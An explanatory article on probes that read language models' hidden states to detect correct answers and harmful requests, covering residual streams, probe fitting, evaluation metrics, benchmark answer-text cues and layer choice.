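# Detecting valid reasoning and toxic text from a language model's hidden states across layers

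## Hidden states, probes and what the detectors try to detect

A large language model is a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. In doing so, it produces millions of intermediate numbers that its users never see. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on these numbers, and some companies now run probes on live services to catch misuse. Most probes use the numbers from one point in the network. Newer detectors use the way the numbers change from layer to layer. Their developers hope these changes contain information that a single point lacks about whether an answer is right, a text is toxic or a request is dangerous.

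### From text to hidden states

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a design that processes text in a stack of similar layers. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, its embedding. That list is the starting value of a running vector. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it:

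h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the token's hidden state after layer l, and f is the layer's computation. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the next layer computed (0.3, 0, −1). Adding the two gives the new hidden state, (2.3, −1, −0.5). The displacement is the hidden state after a layer minus the hidden state before it, which here is the (0.3, 0, −1) that the layer added.

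Since layers only add, the final hidden state equals the embedding plus the sum of all the displacements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this decomposition formally. The embedding and the displacements are therefore enough to rebuild the hidden state at any layer. The running vector is called the residual stream because, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. The usual citation is a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

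The function f consists of two steps. Attention first draws on the hidden states of the current token and all earlier ones, then a feed-forward network works on the current token alone (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Attention is how a token's hidden state comes to hold information about the text before it. Only the last token can draw on the whole text, so many detectors read only that token's hidden state.

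After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a large matrix to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. A final step turns these scores into probabilities (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the full formula). The scores often contain more information than the one word the model outputs.

### Two paths through one grid

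A text of several tokens passing through several layers fills a grid of hidden states. For a four-token text and a three-layer model it looks like this, where h(4,2) means the fourth token after layer 2:

| | "The" | "sky" | "is" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 3 | h(1,3) | h(2,3) | h(3,3) | h(4,3) |
| After layer 2 | h(1,2) | h(2,2) | h(3,2) | h(4,2) |
| After layer 1 | h(1,1) | h(2,1) | h(3,1) | h(4,1) |
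| Embedding | h(1,0) | h(2,0) | h(3,0) | h(4,0) |

Going up a column follows one token's hidden state across layers, while going along a row follows the hidden states at one layer from token to token. Researchers call both paths "trajectories", which causes a good deal of confusion.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a mid-sized open model that Basu, Patel and colleagues studied in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per hidden state, so the grid for a 100-token prompt holds about ten million numbers. Detectors differ in how much of this they use. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) uses only the last token's column and reduces each hidden state in it to a single number. Truth as a Trajectory (TaT), a trained classifier from the 2026 paper of the same name by Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, uses the displacements from every column,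 one token after another.

### What a probe is

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a version of the basic probe that Google uses in practice. They collect texts and label each one, in their case as a cyber-attack request or a harmless one. They run every text through the language model and save the hidden states from a layer near the middle. Then they fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the saved hidden states. The language model is frozen, meaning that its weights never change.

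The simplest classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products and an offset, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The probe flags the input if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. A linear probe on Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,585 learned numbers, compared with about seven billion in the model. For texts with many tokens, the simplest probe used by Kramár and colleagues averages the weighted sums over all tokens. Other probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network.

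A successful probe shows that the label can be predicted from the hidden states, but not that the model uses that information or that the information concerns reasoning or intent. If the wrong answers in a dataset happen to be longer than the right ones, a probe can score well by detecting length.

### Scoring a detector

Take fifteen texts, five harmful and ten harmless, and a probe that gives them these scores:

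- harmful: 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30
- harmless: 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05

With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flags four of the five harmful texts and two of the ten harmless ones.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all texts on the right side of the threshold | 12/15 = 80% |
| True-positive rate, or recall | Share of harmful texts that the probe flags | 4/5 = 80% |
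| False-positive rate | Share of harmless texts that the probe flags | 2/10 = 20% |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are harmful | 4/6 = 67% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.73 |
| AUROC | Share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful text scores higher | 43/50 = 0.86 |
| True-positive rate at a 10% false-positive rate | Recall after raising the threshold until only one harmless text in ten gets a flag | 3/5 = 60% |

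Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. A detector that never flags anything would score 67% on the same texts, with an F1 of zero. Accuracy can also hide unstable verdicts. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran identical probes under different batch sizes and numerical precisions. Two to nine times as many individual verdicts flipped as the change in accuracy implied, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

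AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks positive examples above negative ones, with 0.5 being chance. It needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but less informative about deployment, where somebody has to pick one. On a service where one request in a thousand is harmful, a false-positive rate of 10% means about a hundred false alarms for every harmful request. Safety teams therefore prefer to fix a low false-positive rate and measure how many harmful requests the detector still catches.

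F1 depends on how common the positive class is, so F1 scores are hard to compare across datasets with different proportions of positive examples. Some researchers, including Mohammad and Bayazıt, report macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for each class (0.78 in the example). Multiple-choice studies mostly use selection accuracy, the share of questions on which the correct candidate scores higher than every wrong one.

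### Why read the inside of a model

The plainest reason to use probes is their low cost. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring a language model by having a second one read everything could double the cost. A probe reuses numbers the model has already computed. Their best probes classified cyber-attack prompts almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only for the 8% of cases where the probe's result was uncertain gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

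A probe can also, in principle, stop a response before the model has written the harmful part, as *Undercurrent* (2026) points out, whereas a classifier of the output text can act only after that part is written.

The most ambitious reason for using hidden states is that they might hold information that the output lacks. In one case in *Inside-Out* (2025), a model failed to produce a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, even though an internal score ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. Basu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases. The model's replies identified 65 of the 144 hazardous cases (45%), with a false-positive rate of 16%, while a linear probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

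That second result is weaker than it looks because the hazardous and benign cases came largely from different sources. Of the 144 hazardous cases, 132 were vignettes written by a physician for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only each case's source would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The probe did well even at layer 3 (0.954), roughly as one would expect if much of the signal lay in the wording.

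Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ran a cleaner test in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asking a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did. The model answered YES every time, for an accuracy of exactly 50%, yet a linear probe told valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The answer margin, which is the model's output score for YES minus its score for NO, reached an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. The margin was positive for every conclusion but usually larger for valid ones, so moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to 0.008. The output scores are therefore a better baseline for judging a probe than the model's printed answer.

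### Three meanings of "valid reasoning"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the strict definition logicians use: an argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Its example of a valid argument is absurd: if every toaster is made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then every toaster is a time-travel device. It is invalid to argue that popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lived there, and therefore he was a pope. The conclusion is true, but the premises do not guarantee it, since other people could live there too.

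Villuri and colleagues label validity in this sense, but few others do, and language models often confuse it with plausibility. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B on syllogisms. The model correctly judged every valid argument with a believable conclusion, but only 61% of valid arguments with an unbelievable one. The paper also compared the direction in the hidden states that separates "valid" from "invalid" judgements with the direction that separates "true" from "false". The two were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 (1 would mean identical, 0 unrelated). Some of that overlap may come from the method, which sorted examples by the model's own biased verdicts. However, adding the plausibility direction to the hidden states flipped the model's verdicts on validity, so the method does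 not explain the whole link.

In most work on hidden-state detectors, "valid" means that the final answer is correct. Damirchi and colleagues feed the model a question and one candidate answer, and TaT outputs a "probability of validity". The label is whether the benchmark's answer key lists that candidate as correct. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* (2026), a follow-up to TaT, uses the same kind of label. Answer keys are popular because they are easy to obtain and unambiguous. But the model in these experiments has not written any reasoning, and some questions only require it to recall a fact.

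The remaining sense is a chain of steps without an error. Cancel the sixes in 16/64 and you get 1/4, which is the right answer by a hopeless method. Such cases are common on hard problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts mark the earliest mistake in solutions by open models of the time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on grade-school problems and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level ones. (Their headline "F1" is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on clean ones, a different quantity from the F1 defined above.)

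Stronger models still sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 physics solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They judged 130 to be clean, 83 to have a wrong answer, and 24 to reach the right answer through a reasoning error. A perfect detector of correct answers would accept all 24. But labels for reasoning errors are expensive and unreliable. When the physicists and a parallel panel of AI annotators both found an error in a solution, they named the same step only 51% of the time. These problems largely explain why most studies label only the final answer.

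### Toxic text and harmful requests

Toxic text is itself abusive or hateful. A harmful request is a request for help in causing harm, and it may contain no offensive words, as in a polite question about how to get into a neighbour's email account. Offensive words can also appear without hostile intent, as when a historian quotes a slur.

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) splits the usual single "unsafe" label into three: offensive wording, harmful intent, and usable instructions for doing harm. On a dataset of online comments, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the texts with offensive wording and 33% of those with harmful intent. Those labels are based on scores from another model, GPT-4.1, so the exact figures may be inaccurate. Models generally flagged joking or quoted language too readily and missed hostility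 expressed without offensive words. Even these three labels don't fit a harmful request well, because it asks for instructions rather than containing them.

Datasets also differ in what they label harmful. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on one safety dataset flagged "Show me some bikini wallpapers", which the annotators of another, ToxicChat, had marked as harmless. When a detector's score drops on a new dataset, the detector may have failed, or the annotators may have used a different standard for harm.

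### Unfamiliar data

A test is in-distribution when its examples resemble the training data, and out-of-distribution when they come from a dataset the detector never trained on. Detectors can do much worse on out-of-distribution tests. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction*, a linear probe trained on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday sentence completions, had a selection accuracy of 86.4% on HellaSwag and averaged 45.6% on seven other benchmarks. Kramár and colleagues found a similar problem with prompt length, where probes they trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

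These studies use "out-of-distribution" loosely, often to mean only that the detector is tested on a different benchmark from the one it was trained on. For example, training on ARC-Easy and testing on ARC-Challenge, or the reverse, counts as an out-of-distribution test, even though both sets come from the same collection of science exam questions.

The phrase "out-of-distribution detection" also has an established meaning, which is detecting input that is unlike the training data. A system built for that task and trained on English insults should label a Finnish recipe "unfamiliar", whereas a toxicity detector that generalises well should label it "harmless". TaT and the probes described here are meant to generalise, so they score any text and don't flag text that is unlike their training data.

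## Reasoning benchmarks and what can be guessed from their text

Researchers train most detectors of valid reasoning on multiple-choice tests designed to evaluate language models. The right answers in these tests can differ from the wrong ones in ways unrelated to reasoning. In some tests the right answers tend to be shorter, and in others a person wrote the right answers and a machine wrote the wrong ones. A detector's score therefore means little unless we know how well a program can do from the text alone, sometimes without the question.

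### The benchmarks

| Benchmark | What an item asks | Where the items came from | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge | Grade-school science | School exams | 4 |
| OpenBookQA | Applying a science fact to an everyday situation | Crowdworkers | 4 |
| CommonsenseQA | Ordinary objects and situations | Crowdworkers | 5 |
| SocialIQA | People's motives and reactions | Crowdworkers | 3 |
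| CosmosQA | What a short everyday narrative implies | Crowdworkers | 4 |
| HellaSwag | How a described event continues | People wrote the right answers, a language model the wrong ones | 4 |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question about a passage | Web searches | 2 |
| Story Cloze | Which ending fits a four-sentence story | Crowdworkers | 2 |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | Exams | 4 |

ARC-Challenge contains the science questions that simple retrieval programs got wrong, and ARC-Easy contains the rest. Each OpenBookQA question comes with a fact. In one item, the fact is that using fewer resources usually saves money, the question is how somebody might save for a holiday, and the right answer is to stop eating lunch out. In one SocialIQA item, Tracy resisted an attack and did not go home that evening. The question is what Tracy needed to do first, and the right answer is to find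 somewhere to go.

The quality of these items varies a lot. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing exams. Benchmarks taken from student exams broke far fewer rules than those written by crowdworkers or machines. One question asked where you could get something made of wool that cannot be worn, and its options included both "fabric store" and "clothing factory". A detector could defensibly score both answers highly, but one of those scores would count as an error under the answer key. The audit flagged 18% of HellaSwag items as having more than one correct answer. This figure is approximate because the best automatic checker agreed with human annotators on only about four in five verdicts.

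### From one question to four labelled inputs

One ARC-Challenge question asks for the most likely effect of a planet rotating faster after a meteorite impact. The options are that the planet's density will decrease, its years will lengthen, its days will shorten, or its gravity will strengthen. To train a detector, researchers append each option to the question and run the four texts through the language model separately. The text that ends with the correct answer, shorter days, gets the label 1, and the other three get 0.

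The detector thus receives one candidate at a time, and the four scores are compared only afterwards. This makes the task harder than it is for a person taking the test, who can eliminate options by comparing them. Damirchi and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly on CosmosQA 81.7% of the time when it was given all the options together. When they scored each option separately, by the probability the model gave its words, accuracy fell to 26.1%, about the same as guessing.

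### Per-candidate accuracy and selection accuracy

Suppose two detectors give the planet question these scores, with 0.5 as the threshold for calling an answer valid:

| Candidate | Label | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density will decrease | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Years will become longer | 0 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Days will become shorter | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Gravity will become stronger | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

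Detector A rejects all four candidates, three of them rightly, so its per-candidate accuracy is 75%. Detector B accepts two candidates, one rightly and one wrongly, and rightly rejects the other two, so its accuracy is also 75%. But only A gives its highest score to the correct answer, so only A gets the question right when the highest-scoring candidate is selected.

A detector that has learned nothing can still have high per-candidate accuracy. If it rejects every candidate, it scores 75% on any four-option benchmark, 80% on CommonsenseQA and 67% on SocialIQA. Choosing one candidate at random gives a selection accuracy of 25%, 20% and 33% on the same benchmarks, but its per-candidate accuracy is also misleadingly high. On a four-option question, it labels all four candidates correctly a quarter of the time and two of them correctly otherwise, averaging 62.5%.

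An accuracy of 75% on ARC-Challenge is three times chance if the probe selects one answer from four, but if it judges each candidate separately, it could score the same by rejecting all of them. Damirchi and colleagues report that a linear probe trained and tested on ARC-Challenge scored 75.3%, but they don't define "accuracy". They compare it with the language model's own multiple-choice accuracy, which suggests that they measured selection but doesn't confirm it. The later paper *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* explicitly defines selection accuracy and uses it for its main results. It also reports one per-candidate result on ARC-Challenge, where a stripped-down part of its detector reached 81.2%, about six points above the 75% base rate that the paper gives alongside it.

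Yes-or-no verdicts can be converted into something comparable with selection. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, do this with a rule borrowed from educational testing. For a question with four options, the score is:

- 1/4 if the judge accepts no candidate, which amounts to guessing
- 0 if it accepts some candidates but not the right one
- 1/k if it accepts k candidates and the right one is among them

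Under this rule, a detector that rejects everything gets 25%, as it should. On the planet question, detector A would get 25% and detector B 50%. This reverses their ranking by selection because the rule uses only their verdicts, not their scores.

Selection accuracy assumes that one of the candidates is right, but a user who gets a single answer from a chatbot has no such guarantee and no other answer to compare it with. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked language models to pick an option and then to judge every option separately. The models scored much lower when a question counted as correct only if they accepted the right option and rejected all the others. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* acknowledges that its detector has never been tested on this harder task. High selection accuracy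 shows that a detector ranks answers well, but not whether any fixed threshold would separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Guessing from the answers alone

Story Cloze shows how much the style of an answer can reveal even when the designers took precautions. One group of crowdworkers wrote five-sentence stories. Other workers read the first four sentences and wrote a new right ending and a new wrong one. In one story, John acts silly to impress a woman at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him. In the right ending, she finds this charming and gives him another chance. In the wrong one, John is happy about being rejected. The same person wrote both endings, so differences between authors could not reveal the answer, and each ending had to be sensible when read on its own. The designers tried nine baselines, and all scored close to chance.

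Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, then answered most of the test correctly without using the stories. They trained a logistic regression, a classifier about as simple as a linear probe, on the number of words in the endings and the frequencies of short sequences of words and characters. It chose the right ending in 72.4% of cases, 2.3 points below the best system at the time. A neural language model that did use the stories scored 67.7%.

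The cues were small. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong endings 8.47. Wrong endings also contained fewer pronouns and more negative words, such as "hates". People apparently write differently when asked to write something wrong, and matching authors across right and wrong endings will not remove that difference.

The same classifier was only 64.5% accurate when it judged each ending separately. Comparing the two endings raised accuracy by eight points, since a classifier that wrongly accepts both endings can still score the right one higher. Selection accuracy on a two-option test can therefore make a classifier look much better than its accuracy on separate endings does.

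The 72.4% reached by Schwartz and colleagues is a useful warning about detectors that do well on Story Cloze, even if it isn't exactly the score to beat. Schwartz and colleagues trained on Story Cloze endings, whereas the hidden-state detectors train on another benchmark and are only tested on Story Cloze, so these detectors can't have learned its particular quirks. But negative wording might easily go with wrong answers in the training benchmark too, and a detector that learned this pattern there could use it on Story Cloze.

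HellaSwag has a more serious problem because people wrote its right answers and a language model wrote its wrong ones. In 2024, Balepur and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B the four options without the description of the event, along with ten solved examples. It picked the right option 58.5% of the time. They also trained T5-Large, an older and smaller model, on the options alone, and it reached 72.1%. Chandak and colleagues repeated the exercise with Qwen3-4B, a newer small model, and got 87%.

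The HellaSwag-trained probe in *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* scored 86.4% on its own benchmark, about the same as a classifier that sees the options but not the event they continue. The probe may detect more than that classifier does, but its score gives no reason to think so. Its results on other benchmarks are also consistent with a stylistic cue. It scored 27.1%, barely above chance, on MMLU, where people wrote the questions for exams, and 85.4% on Story Cloze. Like HellaSwag, Story Cloze asks for a continuation of a text, so the probe could have transferred by detecting either what plausibly happens next or which ending sounds natural.

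Attempts to repair HellaSwag have not removed the cues. GoldenSwag is a version that filters out flawed items. Prompting a model with only the options works less well on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on GoldenSwag options reached 93%, six points higher than on HellaSwag.

The correct answer seems much harder to guess from ARC's options. T5-Large learned almost nothing from them, scoring close to a baseline that always picks the most common answer letter. Larger models given a few examples in the prompt beat that baseline, and Balepur and colleagues attribute this to the knowledge these models gained in pretraining. MMLU falls between ARC and HellaSwag. Chandak and colleagues' classifier reached 39% accuracy from the options, where chance is 25%.

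### When guessing is not cheating

A model that answers without seeing the question may have inferred what the question was about rather than relied on a shallow cue. Suppose the options are soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which would be a shallow cue. It could also use knowledge of the world to infer that the question is probably about recycling, and pick the soda can because it is the item people recycle. This second route comes close to answering the original question.

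Balepur and colleagues examined this in their 2024 paper by asking Llama 2 to guess the missing ARC question before answering it. The guess had the same meaning as the original in 42% of the 43 cases where it made sense and the model chose the right option. In the 2026 audit, Balepur and colleagues used question guessing to filter out false signs of shortcuts. Three strong models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) answered from the options and guessed the question, and the researchers counted a shortcut only when the answer was right and the guess was wrong. This reduced the apparent shortcut rate from 83% to 6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. After filtering, the rate was still 31% for HellaSwag, 23% for SocialIQA and 12% for MMLU.

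A trained probe is fairly compared with a trained text classifier, not with these percentages, which describe models that nobody had trained on the benchmark. A probe has seen thousands of labelled examples from its training benchmark, and models learn cues from training that they miss when prompted. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option successor to MMLU. It scored 23% when they prompted it with the options and 41% after they trained it on them.

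The comparison should also give the classifier one candidate at a time, because that is what the detector gets. Some cues can be seen only by comparing options. In one MMLU-Pro chemistry question, for example, nine options have a unit and the correct one, zero, has none. Balepur and colleagues (2024) tested prompts with a single option and no question. On ARC and MMLU, these did worse than prompts that showed all the options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models they compared did better with one option at a time, so the cues there are largely in the individual answers, where a hidden-state detector can pick them up.

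### Length

The simplest text-only rule is to choose the shortest answer. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction* reports what it scores by selection:

| Benchmark | Shortest answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 95.9% | 50% |
| TriviaQA | 88.8% | 50% |
| Story Cloze | 39.3% | 50% |
| HellaSwag | 23.6% | 25% |
| SocialIQA | 22.6% | 33% |
| MMLU | 12.8% | 25% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 25% |
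| ARC-Challenge | 9.8% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.9% | 20% |
| OpenBookQA | 3.8% | 25% |

TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions, and HaluEval is a test of whether a system can spot made-up answers. Both are popular in research on hidden states. The right answer is on average 3.3 tokens shorter than the wrong one on TriviaQA and 11.6 tokens shorter on HaluEval. Classifying HaluEval answers by length alone would be more than 90% accurate.

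Even with matched lengths, HaluEval's correct and incorrect answers would be easy to tell apart, because people wrote the correct ones and a language model wrote the incorrect ones, as with HellaSwag. A classifier given only the number of times each word occurs in an answer separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.966. The paper excludes both benchmarks from its evaluation, which seems clearly right.

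The paper's reasoning about the benchmarks it keeps is less convincing. It is reassured that the shortest-answer rule scores below chance on all of them, but a rule that is wrong far more often than chance can be as informative as one that is right. On OpenBookQA the rule succeeds on 3.8% of questions. If the right answer is the shortest that rarely, discarding the shortest option and guessing among the other three would score 32%, and choosing the longest might do better still. Chandak and colleagues discuss an MMLU-Pro question about which components of complex cells bacteria lack. The right option lists six components, and most of the others list three.

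Ties are the other possible explanation. Many OpenBookQA answers are a few words long, so two or more options will often share the shortest length. If the paper counts a tie as a failure, the score falls below chance even when length is unrelated to correctness. Something similar probably happens on FACTOR, a factual benchmark in the same evaluation whose wrong options change a single fact in a correct text. Its options should be nearly equal in length, yet the rule scores between 1.4% and 5.1% on its three parts, where chance is 25%.

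The rule's 39.3% on Story Cloze could reflect anything from no length cue to a substantial one. The longer ending would be right 60.7% of the time if no stories had endings of equal length, but only as often as the shorter one if 21.4% of stories did. Schwartz and colleagues found that right endings were slightly longer, which suggests a real but small cue. Reporting the longest-answer rule as well, and breaking ties at random, would resolve this ambiguity for every benchmark in the table with little extra work.

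## Probes that read a single layer

The standard probe for correct answers reads one hidden state per text, from a single layer and token position. Researchers disagree about what such probes detect. Some report one direction in the hidden states that separates true from false statements on many subjects, while others report a different direction for each task.

### Fitting a probe

Damirchi and colleagues compare TaT with a typical single-layer linear probe. For every candidate answer in the training set, they save the last token's hidden state after the network's middle layer, then train the probe to predict the answer's validity label from that state. They use separate validation questions to choose training settings, such as how strongly to penalise large weights.

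The classifier is usually a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of learned weights, w·h is the weighted sum of the numbers in h, and b is the offset. The output p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. When w·h + b is −2, 0, or 2, p is 0.12, 0.5, or 0.88, respectively. A threshold of 0.5 therefore accepts every hidden state on one side of a flat boundary. Papers on truthfulness call w, which is perpendicular to that boundary, the "truth direction".

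Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise the following quantity, where the label y is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one:

average of log(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The first term is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. A penalty is useful because probes often have more weights than training examples. For example, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted 4,096 weights to 1,116 sentences about cities. With so many more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually separate its training examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so only its results on new examples are informative.

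A simpler method, the difference of means, sets w to the average hidden state of the correct answers minus that of the incorrect ones. This can fail to separate answers that logistic regression separates. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with correct answers at (1, 0) and (5, 4) and incorrect ones at (0, 0) and (4, 4). The averages are (3, 2) and (2, 2), so w is (1, 0). This probe uses only the first number and scores the incorrect (4, 4) above the correct (1, 0). Logistic regression can learn the weights 1 and −1, which cancel the variation that the two numbers share. Both correct answers then score 1 and both incorrect ones score 0.

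Difference of means and logistic regression usually perform similarly on real hidden states. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, found that a difference of means from just 50 labelled questions matched a logistic regression. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), logistic regression did better within a task, while the difference of means did slightly better across tasks, probably because it is less prone to overfitting the training data. More complex probes don't necessarily help. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that small neural networks did worse than linear probes.

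### Which token to read

The last token's hidden state can carry information about the whole text, but it also depends on which token comes last. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this effect with pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". If both sentences end with a full stop, the last token's embedding is the same in both, and a detector that reads this embedding, before any layer has processed it, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the last token is part of the answer, and the detector's AUROC averaged 0.534 across six models. Damirchi and colleagues' probe reads the last token of the answer, so it may partly detect which words tend to end correct answers.

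The prompt also changes the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the directions in the two formats were almost at right angles. Most of this change depended on the closing "Answer:", because without it the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. A plausible reason is that with this ending, the last token comes right before the model's verdict, so the probe can read that verdict.

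### Which layer to read

Damirchi and colleagues tested how much the layer matters by training probes on each of the last 16 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 32 layers:

| Training set | Middle layer | Best layer | Worst layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 71.0% | 71.9% (15th from the end) | 66.3% (4th from the end) |
| ARC-Easy | 72.4% | 73.8% (13th) | 68.2% (12th) |
| OpenBookQA | 67.1% | 69.2% (15th) | 56.0% (2nd) |

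The paper presents these as accuracies on each dataset, but they appear to be averages over its nine benchmarks. The middle-layer figures are identical to the nine-benchmark averages in its main results. In those results, the ARC-Challenge probe scores 75.3% on ARC-Challenge itself.

No layer was best for every training set, and Damirchi and colleagues conclude that picking one is unprincipled. However, the best layer beat the middle one by only 0.9 to 2.1 points, so the middle layer was a reasonable default. Even the best layers scored lower on average than TaT, which scored 78% to 80%. For ARC-Easy, the best and worst layers are adjacent but almost six points apart. Adjacent hidden states differ by a single displacement, so this gap suggests that much of the variation is noise from fitting the probes.

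Because of that noise, choosing the layer on test data inflates results. Even if 29 probes have no real skill, some will do well on a small test set by luck, and reporting the best one presents that luck as accuracy. Vicidomini measured the effect on 45 pairs of common facts by randomly swapping the "true" and "false" labels within each pair, rerunning the whole procedure, and keeping the best of 29 layers. The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance, and it exceeded 0.664 in one run in twenty. The real labels gave 0.938, so luck explains little of that result. Choosing the layer on separate validation data prevents the inflation.

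A layer chosen on validation data from the training task can still transfer badly. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked nearly every false sentence above every true one. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would produce this result. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

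In some models, a probe that reads a middle layer can still fail on negated sentences. Vicidomini fitted a direction to affirmative sentences halfway up the network in Qwen2.5-1.5B. That direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. Averaging the directions for affirmative and negated sentences raised the AUROC on negated facts to 0.954.

### Do truth probes transfer?

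The current debate began in 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on hidden states to recognise true statements. It also worked on subjects that were not in its training data. Other researchers soon showed that a linear probe did about as well. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the original probes lost roughly 20 points of accuracy when the statements contained "not".

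In 2024, *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared about 1,500 linear probes on Llama 2 13B, using eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. It measured each probe's relative accuracy on a new dataset, which is its accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. Among probes from layer 13 of 40 upwards, 36% had a relative accuracy above 80%. The best, at 92.8%, was a difference-of-means probe trained on sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, which seems an unlikely source of a general notion of truth. Relative accuracy can make weak probes look good, however. On a two-option task where the best probe is 90% accurate, random guessing has a relative accuracy of 56%, and a probe with a relative accuracy of 80% is right only 72% of the time.

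Damirchi and colleagues' results for linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B are more mixed:

| Training set | Accuracy on the same benchmark | Average on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 75.3% | 70.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| CosmosQA | 81.6% | 69.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 68.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 83.2% | 65.1% |
| HellaSwag | 88.6% | 62.6% |
| SocialIQA | 69.3% | 59.2% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 50.6% |

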